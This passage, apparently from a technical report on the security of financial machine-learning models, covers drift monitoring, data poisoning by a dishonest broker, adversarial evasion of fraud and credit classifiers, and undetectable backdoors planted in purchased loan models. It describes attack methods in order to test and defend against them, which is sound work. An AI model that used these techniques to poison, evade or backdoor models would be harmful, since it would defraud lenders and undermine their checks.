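The population stability index (PSI) never reaches 0.001 when each month is compared with the previous one. Lowering the threshold would not help, because chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.0018 with 10,000 applicants a month. When each month is compared with the original baseline, the PSI climbs to 0.083 after a year and passes 0.1, the conventional threshold for investigation, in month 13. By then, 6.5% of all applicants are in the wrong band.

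The lender can detect the shift much sooner with the fixed baseline if it takes sample size into account. With 10,000 applicants in each sample and no real change, the PSI exceeds about 0.0034 only 5% of the time. A test with that threshold would detect the shift in month 3 more than 90% of the time. If the lender used ADWIN to track whether each applicant falls into the lowest band, with a 5% false-alarm setting, it would detect the shift in about month 5 and then start to discard the data that reflect the original shares.

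These readings don't identify a cause, because the table would be the same if the lender's customers really had improved by 0.5% a month. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated. After a few years of genuine drift, the index may stay above the threshold, and the lender then has to reset the baseline, which makes all the accumulated change part of the new one. If the lender resets the baseline after month 12, the shift can continue until month 19, when only 0.5% of applicants remain in the lowest band, without the index ever reaching 0.1.

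A rolling baseline is still useful for sudden changes, such as a broken data feed, because it shows the month they happened. Neither baseline works if the lender redraws the bands after each retraining so that every band again holds a tenth of applicants, because the PSI is then always zero, whatever the model has learned.

### Experiments on adversarial drift

Korycki and Krawczyk were early to ask what happens to drift detectors when someone creates the drift on purpose. They used twelve data streams of at least a million records each, six artificial and six real, from fields such as particle physics and network security but not finance. In one experiment they randomly mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records. In another they inserted 10 to 100 batches of 250 artificial records, each batch forming a consistent but false pattern. They paired five standard detectors and one of their own with the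 same kind of classifier and measured how accurate it remained.

With 5% or 10% of labels wrong, accuracy fell but stayed acceptable. At higher levels, all five standard detectors failed to identify when to update the model, and accuracy often approached that of guessing. False records that agree with one another mislead a model more efficiently than scattered errors do. By the study's own measure, the false patterns did more damage than the random wrong labels, even though 100 batches of them amount to only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of any stream.

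The study's own detector learns to reconstruct typical records, limits the influence of records that look corrupted, and treats a trend in the reconstruction error as a sign of drift. It ranked first on all twelve streams, but the robustness scores should be interpreted carefully because the published formula defines a loss, where lower is better, while the tables rank higher values as better. The study also measured the classifier's accuracy, which is different from how often a detector correctly attributed a drift to an adversary.

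A deeper difficulty is that Korycki and Krawczyk's design assumes genuine drift will become increasingly present as a stream goes on, while attacks will be periodic and small. The broker's shift of 0.5% a month grows steadily, so it would pass as genuine by that criterion.

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) trained five streaming classifiers on traffic from internet-connected household devices that contained wrong labels or added noise. They recorded the alarms of EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors. One classifier set off 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the training labels were wrong. The alarms almost never coincided with poisoned records, and Nwokoye and colleagues warn against taking an alarm as proof of poisoning.

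The warning is sound, but these numbers support it less than they seem to. The classifier with 13 alarms has the same accuracy and precision as one that puts every record in the majority class, so it made the same errors with or without the poisoning. Also, even when every training record had a wrong label, no alarm coincided with a mislabeled record, which suggests that the alarms came from a different part of the data. A second, more informative classifier set off no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 19%. So attacks that do enough damage can set off drift alarms.

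Solozobov's experiment is closer to finance and uses IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% are fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked its scores, input features and uncertainty over five later windows with three monitors that need no outcomes. The combined monitor reacted in all five windows when he added growing noise to three features, and also when he changed features and labels together. It reacted in none when he relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate and left the features unchanged.

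The zero follows from the experiment's design, because none of the three monitors uses labels and Solozobov did not retrain the model on the false ones, so the scores could not change. A lender that retrains monthly would train its next model on the false labels, and they would then affect its scores, where a monitor might detect the change. The result applies to the interval before that retraining, when the corrupted records are already in the database and every monitor reads normal.

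Counting the fraud labels would have exposed the larger changes. The relabelling reduced the observed fraud rate to 3.6%, 3.0%, 2.0%, 0.9% and finally 0.2% in successive windows. In the unaltered data, the 30-day rate ranges from 2.5% to 4.0%. A check on the fraud rate would have caught the third and later windows but missed the first two, in which about a tenth and then a quarter of the frauds had false labels.

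Large attacks are easier to find. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning an insurance-fraud model cut the share of frauds it caught from 88% to 47%. An insurer with as few as 20 frauds confirmed by its own investigators would normally notice a fall that large, but it would need many more confirmed frauds to notice a fall from 88% to 85%.

*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested the opposite risk, that natural drift makes a detector of adversarial inputs raise false alarms. The study set the alarm threshold so that 5% of legitimate cases would exceed it, froze the detector, and then simulated drift for 20 steps. The false alarm rate rose only to between 5.4% and 6.2% on XBlock, a graph of cryptocurrency transactions, but reached 13.2% on a graph of Reddit data. Since a detector that is usable on one population can raise too many false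 alarms on another, a firm has to measure the false alarm rate under drift on its own data.

### Tests that separate poisoning from natural drift

None of these studies tested whether a detector could distinguish drift caused by an adversary from other drift in financial data. A lender can come closer to telling them apart by running its own controlled comparisons instead of monitoring a data stream.

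The simplest comparison uses a fixed, protected set of past applications, called a reference set. After each retraining, the lender scores the set again and compares every applicant's new score with the old one. Because the inputs are the same, a change in who applies this month can't directly change these scores. Any difference has to come from what the model learned. In the example, a random reference set of 2,000 applicants would contain about 10 whose scores jump from the lowest band to the highest in the first month, and about 120 after a year.

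A retrained model never reproduces every score exactly, so the lender must know how much movement is normal. It can retrain several times on random resamples of data it trusts and record how far individual scores move. Suppose such retraining moves one applicant in a thousand by nine bands. Among 2,000 applicants, about two such moves would be expected, and the chance of seeing ten or more would be about 1 in 20,000. The lender should compare each new model with the first one as well as with its predecessor, because poisoning meant to benefit someone keeps pushing scores in the same direction, while random movements partly cancel out over the months.

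A reference set shows that the model has learned something new about a kind of applicant, but real concept drift changes the set's scores too. To find the cause, the lender can train two versions of the current model with the same settings, one on all the data and one without a single data source, here the broker's records, and score the reference set with both. If the applicants who jumped nine bands stay in the lowest band in the second version, the broker's records caused the jump.

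Removing any large block of data changes a model somewhat, so the lender needs a comparison here too. It can remove the same number of records at random from the other sources, and repeat this 20 times. If removing the broker's records changes more reference scores than any of the 20 random removals, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%, provided the broker's customers resemble everyone else's. Often they don't, and a broker who specialises in the self-employed, for example, will have an unusual influence on the model even without fraud. Removing the records of each honest specialist broker in turn gives a fairer comparison.

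A study of scientific data offers some evidence that cross-checking sources is useful. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents audited datasets that might be poisoned. How consistent a dataset was with others was the strongest predictor of a high risk rating, ahead of statistical anomalies within it. However, the agents themselves assigned the ratings based on these same checks, so the result shows what they relied on more than what detects poisoning.

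Leaving out one source does not help if two brokers report the same false records, because the model can learn them from either one. Leaving out a source is also harder when the model updates continuously instead of training from scratch. The lender has to restore a version saved before the broker's first delivery and repeat all later updates without the broker's data, which is only possible if it kept that version and the data for those updates.

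It also helps to know which part of the customer base has changed. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish global drift, which affects a whole stream, from local drift, which affects only some regions or groups. A rise in interest rates affects borrowers from every sales channel, while a broker can falsify only the broker's own records. Suppose the broker supplies a fifth of all applicants, spread evenly over the bands, and all the applicants who change band come from this broker. The monthly shift of 0.5% of all applicants is then 2.5% of the broker's applicants. Against the original baseline, the PSI for this group is 0.013 in the first month, 0.055 in the second and 0.146 in the third. It passes 0.1 ten months earlier than the PSI for the whole portfolio. By the fourth month the broker's lowest band would be empty, so a longer attack would have to spread to other applicants.

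The lender should break down the inputs as well as the scores. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* explains that one attribute can move applicants towards lower risk while another moves them towards higher risk, leaving the average predicted default rate unchanged. But a change concentrated in one group does not prove manipulation, since the closure of a large factory also affects one town and one kind of worker.

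A lender can use verified outcomes to determine whether the new model has learned something true. The lender keeps a model frozen from an earlier date, runs it on current applicants alongside the live one, and checks which model was right where they disagreed. The live model should be right more often if customers have really changed, while the frozen model should be right more often if the live one has learned from false records.

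Finding out which model is right takes few cases when the two disagree widely. For example, the live model might give each of 20 approved borrowers a 1% probability of default, and the frozen model 20%. The chance that two or more of them default is less than 2% if the live model is right and about 93% if the frozen model is right. The main drawback is waiting up to a year for the defaults, although missed payments in the first months may give an earlier indication. The outcomes have to come from the lender's own payment records or another source that the broker can't edit.

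The frozen model must also predate the poisoning, so a challenger model trained last month on the broker's records is no use as a reference. But a model frozen years ago gives different results from the live one for many applicants, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. If the lender keeps several frozen versions, it can see in which month a difference began and compare that with the dates of the broker's deliveries.

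### Customers drift anyway

A risk manager may object, with good reason, that all of this treats normal business as suspicious. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gets another enquiry and many scores get worse, although nobody has become a worse risk. In the same review, a strict test on a sample of 100,000 raises an alarm when the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%.

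False alarms also add up. If the lender checks 50 customer groups every month and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, its 600 checks a year will produce about six false alarms. If real poisoning happens once in ten years, the lender will investigate about 60 false alarms for each real case.

The lender can reduce the number of false alarms that people must investigate by running the tests in stages. Group-level PSI and reference-set scores take little computation, so the lender can calculate them after every retraining. It then retrains the model without the suspect source only if those checks raise an alarm. If this second test wrongly implicates an honest source 5% of the time, people would have to investigate about three of the 60 false alarms over ten years. The real figure will be higher, because one honest event, such as a broker entering a new market, can trigger both tests.

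Seasonal changes cause some predictable false alarms. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) cites the yearly rise in fraud around Black Friday as a case of recurring drift. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes most of the seasonal pattern and still leaves a slow shift visible. In the example, this comparison gives 0.083 in month 12 and passes 0.1 in month 16, three months later than the comparison with the fixed baseline.

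The consequences of an alarm also depend on how the lender responds. Retraining immediately on the newest data is the worst response if those data are poisoned. The lender can instead keep an earlier version in use while it checks the sources, although that model will be slightly out of date. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that, on one fraud dataset, a model trained on the first period showed no statistically significant loss of performance in later windows, even though the fraud rate varied between about 3.1% and 4.3%. A lender can measure how much performance it would lose by testing the frozen models it already keeps on its own data. If a three-month-old version does nearly as well as the current one, the lender has time to check a suspect source before its records reach the live model.

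## Attack tests on fraud and credit models

The dishonest broker had to corrupt the lender's records and wait for the next retraining, but someone who wants a single payment or loan approved can alter only the submission, leaving the model and its training data unchanged. Fingerprints, a frozen copy of the model and the PSI then show nothing unusual, as with the loan officer's false expenses. The firm can still measure in advance how easily its model gives the wrong answer by running an adversarial evaluation, in which a tester takes frauds that the model catches, alters them in ways a real fraudster could, and counts how many the model then misses.

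### What a thief can change in a card payment

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $900 laptop online at three in the morning, and this is the card's sixth purchase in 24 hours. The fraud model blocks the payment. The thief can pick a cheaper laptop, wait until the afternoon, connect through a server in another city, or use another stolen card. He can't edit the number of purchases in the last 24 hours, because the payment firm counts them from its own records. He can only change it indirectly, for example by switching to a card that nobody has used in that time, which drops the count to 1.

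In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, altered only the fields that a fraudster controls and then recalculated the fields that the firm derives from them. For example, if a card has spent $1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 means the hourly total must fall to $1,150. They also interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, scaled so that making every change to its maximum would total 100.

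| Field | Can the thief change it? | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Yes | 3 |
| Location | Yes, by faking it | 4 |
| Time of payment | Yes, by up to a week | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Yes, from 2% to five times the original | Up to 26 |
| Card | Yes, with another stolen card | 33 if only the number changes, 49 if all card details change |
| Card's purchases in 24 hours | Only through the time or the card | None of its own |

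The costs are illustrative, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, and another firm would need its own.

Most attack methods come from research on images, where a change counts as small if no pixel moves far from its original value. That measure doesn't work for payments. If the standard deviation is $200 for amounts and 3 for the 24-hour count, cutting a purchase from $900 to $400 moves the amount by 2.5 standard deviations, while lowering the count from 6 to 5 moves it by only a third of one. The change the thief can't make therefore counts as much smaller than the one he can make in seconds. Categories are also a problem, because models usually store the card brand as a row of 0s with a single 1, and a small numerical change can produce an impossible payment that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard.

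### Running the test

Before generating any cases, the tester has to decide what the attacker can change, what he knows and what resources he has. An attacker may know the model completely, see only its decisions, or have built an imitation from similar data. A firm testing its own model can start by assuming the attacker knows it completely, because that tends to reveal more weaknesses, and then repeat the test assuming only what a fraudster could plausibly know. The attacker's resources also limit how many attempts he can make, since he may lose a card each time a payment is blocked.

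An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. Melo and colleagues made 500 random attempts on each fraud and counted the attack as successful if any attempt got through. The success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much the changes were allowed to cost. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 80% over 500 attempts would mean about 0.3% per attempt, and a thief limited to ten attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. In practice, some frauds pass on almost any attempt and others never do, so the tester should report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

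Some defences aim to raise that number. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines different models and chooses among their answers partly at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each response. The drawback is that replaying the same payment may give a different answer unless the firm has saved the random seed. The paper also gives the example of a fraudster who splits a large transaction into several small ones, each below the level that the model flags. A test of single payments would miss this, so the tester has to attack whole sequences of payments and count the total that gets through.

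Ranking weaknesses by money lost can give a different order from ranking them by success rate. Suppose a model blocks 100 frauds of $900 each. If one alteration gets 40 of them through but requires cutting each to $300, the firm loses $12,000. If another gets only 15 through at the full amount, the firm loses $13,500.

A test in which every attack fails needs further checking, because the sample may be too small or the search for a successful attack too weak. If none of 100 altered frauds gets past the model, the true success rate could still be about 3%. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, two models made of many decision trees still caught over 99% of attacks after the tester altered the attacks to avoid detection. Such models' scores change in steps, and a simple search can miss the step that matters, so the study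 also solved the evasion problem exactly for the permitted range of changes. This confirmed that the models were robust within that range, though an attacker who can make other changes might still succeed.

### Early studies of loans and fraud

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, asked what it would take for a false loan application to escape a reviewer's notice. They assumed that a reviewer looks hard at income and barely at less important fields, such as the number of pets. So they multiplied the change r in each field by the field's importance v before measuring the total:

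perceptibility = ‖(r₁v₁, r₂v₂, …)‖

For instance, a change of 0.3 in income, with an importance of 0.9, adds 0.27. A change of 1.0 in the number of pets, with an importance of 0.1, adds only 0.10.

Ballet and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on four public credit datasets, using 250 test cases from each. Their method reversed the decision in almost 95% of cases on three datasets and 86% on the fourth. DeepFool, an established method for attacking image models, succeeded nearly every time. DeepFool's changes were also smaller by ordinary distance, but their method's changes were less perceptible by the weighted measure.

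Ballet and colleagues used each field's correlation with the outcome as a proxy for how much attention a reviewer would pay to it. They also dropped categorical fields with no natural order and treated whole numbers as continuous. Their experiment shows that a neural network's decision can depend heavily on fields that correlate only weakly with repayment. It does not show whether a human reviewer would have missed the changes to the applications, because no loan officer looked at them.

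In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony tested attacks under conditions closer to those of a working fraud system. They used German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky ones as frauds. Their model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192, and it caught 82 of the risky applications in the test set. They didn't let the attack alter four fields that an applicant can't change, including age and credit history, and they assumed that a human reviewer would check ten of the twenty fields.

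Cartella and colleagues tried three attack methods from a standard software library on a lender's model, and at first none succeeded. The library used a cut-off of 0.5, which suits balanced image problems, and stopped changing an application once it scored below that. The lender's real cut-off was lower, so it would still have rejected these applications. With the real cut-off entered, all three methods succeeded on all 82 applications. A tester who relied on the first result would have wrongly called the model safe.

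Many of these successes were useless to a fraudster. With one method, 87% of the values were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field containing some other value. Correcting the values left the success rate at 100%. Cartella and colleagues then penalized changes to reviewed fields more heavily, and with one of the methods the number of such changes fell from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. Locking the four fields raised that number only to 228. One application passed after a change to only the applicant's checking account status, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender can check that field against a bank statement, so lenders can also use the attack test to find which fields are worth verifying.

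In their last experiment, Cartella and colleagues tested the method on a production system. They built an imitation model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the system. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could be between about 5% and 27%. The researchers gave no details of the system, for confidentiality, and assumed throughout that the attacker has the training data, which few outsiders would. The experiment still shows that changes found on an imitation can work on the real model, although the method did not repeat its 100% success rate.

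In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues proposed seven properties an altered record should have to escape notice. It should stay close to the original, change few fields, fit the overall distribution of the data, and avoid large changes in fields that normally vary little. It should also leave fixed facts such as race unchanged, use only possible values, and keep related fields consistent. They tested five attack methods on five datasets, including German Credit.

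In these tests, the more successful attacks tended to be easier to notice. Against a neural network on the German Credit dataset, DeepFool succeeded 81% of the time and another method 62%, but DeepFool's records deviated almost five times as much from the data's normal pattern. All the methods altered nearly every numerical field, as they would alter every pixel of an image. In one record from a criminal-justice dataset, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group at "greater than 45". A simple rule checking that the two fields agree would reject that record before the model scored it.

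The success rates that He and colleagues report probably understate the damage. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer on the altered record is wrong, and they include records the model got wrong before the attack. The highest success rates are almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy. For one model on German Credit, the success rate was 81% and the accuracy 80.5%; for one on tumour data, they were 98.4% and 98.3%. An attack that reversed every answer would produce this pattern, because it would also turn wrong answers into right ones. The 81% may therefore mean that hardly any correct answers survived. Cartella and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only cases that the model had caught.

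### Benchmarks with financial rules

*TabularBench* (2024), which compares deep-learning models on tabular data, found that ignoring such rules makes models look more robust than they are and leads to poor choices of model and defence. *TabAttackBench* (2025) covers eleven datasets but uses five attack methods taken from image research.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark specifically for fraud and credit. It tests three types of model on four public datasets and compares three ways of handling the rules for valid records: ignoring them, discarding invalid records after the attack, or enforcing the rules during the attack's search.

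In the Lending Club loan dataset, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, interest rate and term. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the two no longer match and a validity check rejects the record. If the attack also changes the instalment to $315.54, the record passes.

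When the tester discarded invalid records after the attack, an average of only 3.7 valid records reversed the neural network's decision. With the same limit on the size of each change, an average of 2,832.3 records reversed it when the attack followed the rules and changed only fields that a borrower controls. If the attack covered the whole test set of about 27,000 loans, the first figure suggests that the model is almost immune, and the second that about one loan in ten is vulnerable. The first figure is low because the attack did not account for instalments.

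Obeying the rules and restricting the attacker to editable fields are separate requirements. On IEEE-CIS, the card data that Solozobov used, making the attack obey the rules increased the number of valid successes, but restricting it to fields a fraudster controls reduced that number again. A tester who applied only one requirement would misjudge the risk. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes automatically repairing records that break some kinds of rule as an open problem, although its attacks satisfied the nine rules of the Lending Club data in most cases, so the tester should still check every record at the end.

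Like image research, FraudBench allows only small changes, and no processed field may change by more than 0.1. This limit permits small adjustments to an amount but not a switch from one category to another. Yet switching cards was among the most effective changes that Melo and colleagues found. Simple models are also vulnerable. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), changing one yes-or-no field per record reduced the accuracy of small decision trees by at least 60% on two credit datasets and one criminal-justice dataset. Only one tree was unaffected. A bank that tests only small numerical changes would not find this weakness.

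### What adversarial training gains and costs

The usual fix is adversarial training. The firm finds alterations that get frauds past the current model, adds the altered cases to the training data labelled as fraud, trains the model further and repeats the search. Melo and colleagues did this with a dataset of about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Their original model caught 58% of frauds when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate payments.

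Under moderately strong attacks, the original model's performance fell by about 30%, and under the strongest attacks it was no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of the 30% loss but reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. Both losses are measured on the part of the AUC where no more than 1% of legitimate payments raise an alarm, since no firm could investigate many more.

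Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters adapt. If it loses 5% on every fraud but recovers the 30% lost on frauds adapted to the model, the firm breaks even when one fraud in six is adapted, because a sixth of 30% is 5%. With a loss of 4%, the break-even share is about 13%, and with 7% it is about 23%. A firm can estimate its own share from past investigations, but these will omit adapted frauds that nobody caught.

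Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training. A model that Melo and colleagues trained only against cheap changes, which excluded switching cards, withstood small attacks better than models trained against everything. *FraudBench* found adversarial training the strongest of the defences it tested and capping extreme values unreliable. Capping limits any value more than three standard deviations from the average, and an attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely reaches that limit.

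After a repair, the tester has to search for new attacks on the repaired model, because it may have learned only the old cases. She should use frauds that were not used in the training, include at least one kind of change that the training did not cover, and measure performance on unaltered payments again. She needs about 82 frauds for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of confirming that a repair has cut the attack success rate from 40% to 20%.

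### Credit models in calm and volatile markets

A model that withstands attacks in one year may not do so in another. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) compared credit models from calm and stressed periods, using Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015. The periods were defined by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. Baviskar classed 166,027 loans from periods when the VIX was below 15 as calm and 100,976 from periods when it was above 20 as stressed, and excluded the loans in between.

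The study trained a separate model for each period, with the same settings, and tested each on 2,000 loans. The attack could change each input by up to 0.1 and had ten steps to find the most damaging combination of changes.

| Measure | Calm, before and after attack | Stressed, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.0000 → 0.9554 | 1.0000 → 0.9123 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 59.4% | 99.7% → 61.6% |
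| Predicted loss per loan | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 |

The attack lowered the AUC by 0.0446 in the calm period and by 0.0877 in the stressed one, 1.97 times as much. The two models had performed almost identically before the attack, so ordinary validation would not have revealed this difference. The gap between the two attacked models is about three standard errors, so the choice of test loans is unlikely to explain it.

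The other measures don't support the claim that stress makes models more fragile. Accuracy and predicted loss both worsened slightly more in the calm period. Baviskar calculates the loss from the model's own predicted default rates, so it rose because the attacked model predicted more defaults. It doesn't measure money that a lender would have lost.

Missed defaults did rise more in the stressed period at one cut-off, by 4.1 percentage points against 1.4 in the calm period. With about 350 defaults in each test set, that is roughly 15 loans against 5. But the description of the cut-offs can't be right. Baviskar says the strictest one flags the riskiest 5% of loans and reports that it missed only 4.3% of defaults in the calm period before any attack. Since 17.4% of the calm-period loans defaulted, a model that flags 5% of them must miss at least 71% of the defaults.

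The perfect AUC before the attack is a more serious problem, because nobody can predict every default from a loan application. A perfect score usually means that some input, such as money recovered after a default, reveals the outcome. Baviskar attributes the score instead to how well the sampled features separate the two groups. If the models did rely on such an input, the experiment measured how easily an attack disturbs information that no lender has when deciding on a loan.

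The attack may also have been weak. Baviskar estimated which way to move each input by changing it by 0.0001 and observing the score. But these were tree models, whose scores change in steps, so an adjustment that small will usually not affect the score.

Even without these problems, the comparison could not isolate the effect of stress, because each period had its own model and the calm-period model was trained on far more loans. A lender that wants to know whether volatile markets make its model more vulnerable can attack one model with loans from both periods. It can also train pairs of models on random halves of the loans from a single period. If the ratio between the two models in a pair is often near 2, a ratio of 1.97 between periods is not evidence of an effect of stress.

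### Do explanations shift before predictions fail?

Baviskar also proposed a warning signal based on feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a score. The study uses SHAP, a common method that adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

Suppose the average predicted default rate is 18%, and one applicant has high debt and recent late payments. The model would predict 24% from the debt alone, 22% from the late payments alone, and 30% from both. Debt adds 6 points if it is included first and 8 if it is included second, so its attribution is the average, 7 points. Late payments add 4 or 6 points, so their attribution is 5. The two attributions add up to the 12-point difference between 18% and 30%.

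Baviskar's index compares the attributions for the same loan before and after an attack. It averages three numbers: the overall similarity of the two sets of attributions, the similarity of their rankings, and a language model's rating of how consistent the two explanations are. An index of 1 means no change. The index under attack was 0.90 in the calm period and 0.68 in the stressed one. Baviskar suggests closer monitoring below 0.75 and manual review below 0.65.

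Baviskar argues from these numbers that explanations shift before predictions fail. The index was 24.4% lower in the stressed period than in the calm one, while the attack reduced the AUC by only 8.8%. But the first figure compares two attacked models, and the second compares one model before and after an attack. The measures also have different scales, and using accuracy instead of AUC would have reversed the conclusion. In the calm period, the attack made about four in ten predictions wrong, but the index was 0.90, well above the threshold for closer monitoring, so it would have given no warning of this severe failure.

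The experiment can't show whether the explanation or the decision changed first, because it applied the attack at only one strength, with no sequence over time. Baviskar leaves that question to future work, and the claim rests on this one preprint. A proper test would increase the attack in small steps and record, for each loan, when the explanation crosses its alarm level and when the decision changes. The tester should set the alarm level using harmless changes to the same loans, to learn how often it gives false alarms. If the explanation and the decision were equally likely to change first, the explanation would change first in at least 59 of 100 loans less than 5% of the time.

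Even if explanations shift first, a bank couldn't use this index on live applications, because it requires both the original and the altered version of an application, and the bank receives only the altered one. Comparing this month's average attributions with last month's would have the same problems with drift and small numbers of altered cases as the PSI.

Attackers can also make explanations misleading, so a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation. She can check the important inputs against documents from a source the applicant can't edit, and test the explanation on a trusted copy of the model. In the example, removing the debt information should lower the predicted default rate from 30% to 22%. If the prediction hardly changes, debt was not the reason for the score, even if the explanation lists it.

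## Hidden triggers in a purchased lending model

The attack tests on fraud and credit models look for unintentional weaknesses, but a developer who builds a model for someone else can add one deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret method for slightly altering any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The firm can then sell "profile-cleaning" to people the bank would refuse.

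Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, and the alteration that sets it off is called the trigger. Checking a fingerprint of the parameters doesn't reveal a backdoor, because it only confirms that the bank is running the model it bought. Rescoring a reference set doesn't reveal one either if the backdoor was there from the start.

### Why the usual figures stay normal

The bank validates the model on past applications, none of which contain the trigger. The backdoored model scores these as a model without the backdoor would, so its accuracy, AUC, calibration and score distribution look normal.

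Once the model is in use, customers who have bought the trigger appear in the data. But if only 20 of 10,000 applicants have bought it, neither the PSI nor the default figures will reliably show them, as with the small exchange of scores in the ten-band example.

Testing the model on random inputs is no better. If one input in a million triggers the behaviour, the probability that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

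(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

The tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Even then she may not notice, because the model's output looks like any other approval. She would have to know that a model without the trigger would have refused the loan. The trigger can also be much rarer. If it depends on a secret 20-digit number, a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss it.

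### What the theory rules out

Choosing test inputs more cleverly doesn't help a tester who has only black-box access, meaning that she can submit applications and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will detect, because the test won't find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many altered applications still can't produce a new one. The bank therefore couldn't use an altered application from a customer who confessed to generate more.

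A tester with white-box access receives the complete model, including its parameters, but may still be unable to detect a hidden trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two special kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that turns the inputs into many random waves and fits a simple model to them. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the developer uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for the Fourier method assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions. The proof for the network assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph.

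*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose honest weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can outperform the owner of the Fourier backdoor, so this kind of backdoor gives the developer no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

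*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how. Vendors may obfuscate for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data. The proof assumes that a very strong form of obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated one, so it doesn't apply if the bank insists on a readable model.

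Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem covers a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. It holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. No test can distinguish backdoored from honest models by more than a margin of roughly √(m/n). This margin is small for a large image compressed into a few numbers. For a loan application with 68 fields compressed into 10 numbers, it is about 0.38 before constants and logarithmic factors, which leaves a lot of room for detection. The backdoor turns an input into a very different one that gets almost the same output, which is a weaker ability than approving anyone on demand.

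These theorems rule out a general test that could certify every purchased model as clean. They don't show that detectors fail against ordinary backdoors, which an attacker creates by poisoning the training data with false records. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected that such backdoors would probably be detectable.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to remove backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing your hands to remove germs whether or not you can see them. The method builds on self-correction, which *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes as turning a program that is correct on most inputs into one that is correct on every input with high probability.

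Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers on a clock-like scale but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The answer no longer depends on what the program does with x and y themselves. All three steps are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is correct about 99% of the time.

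A bank could do something similar if default risk were a linear function of the application data:

1. It checks that the purchased model is accurate on a random sample of cases with known outcomes.
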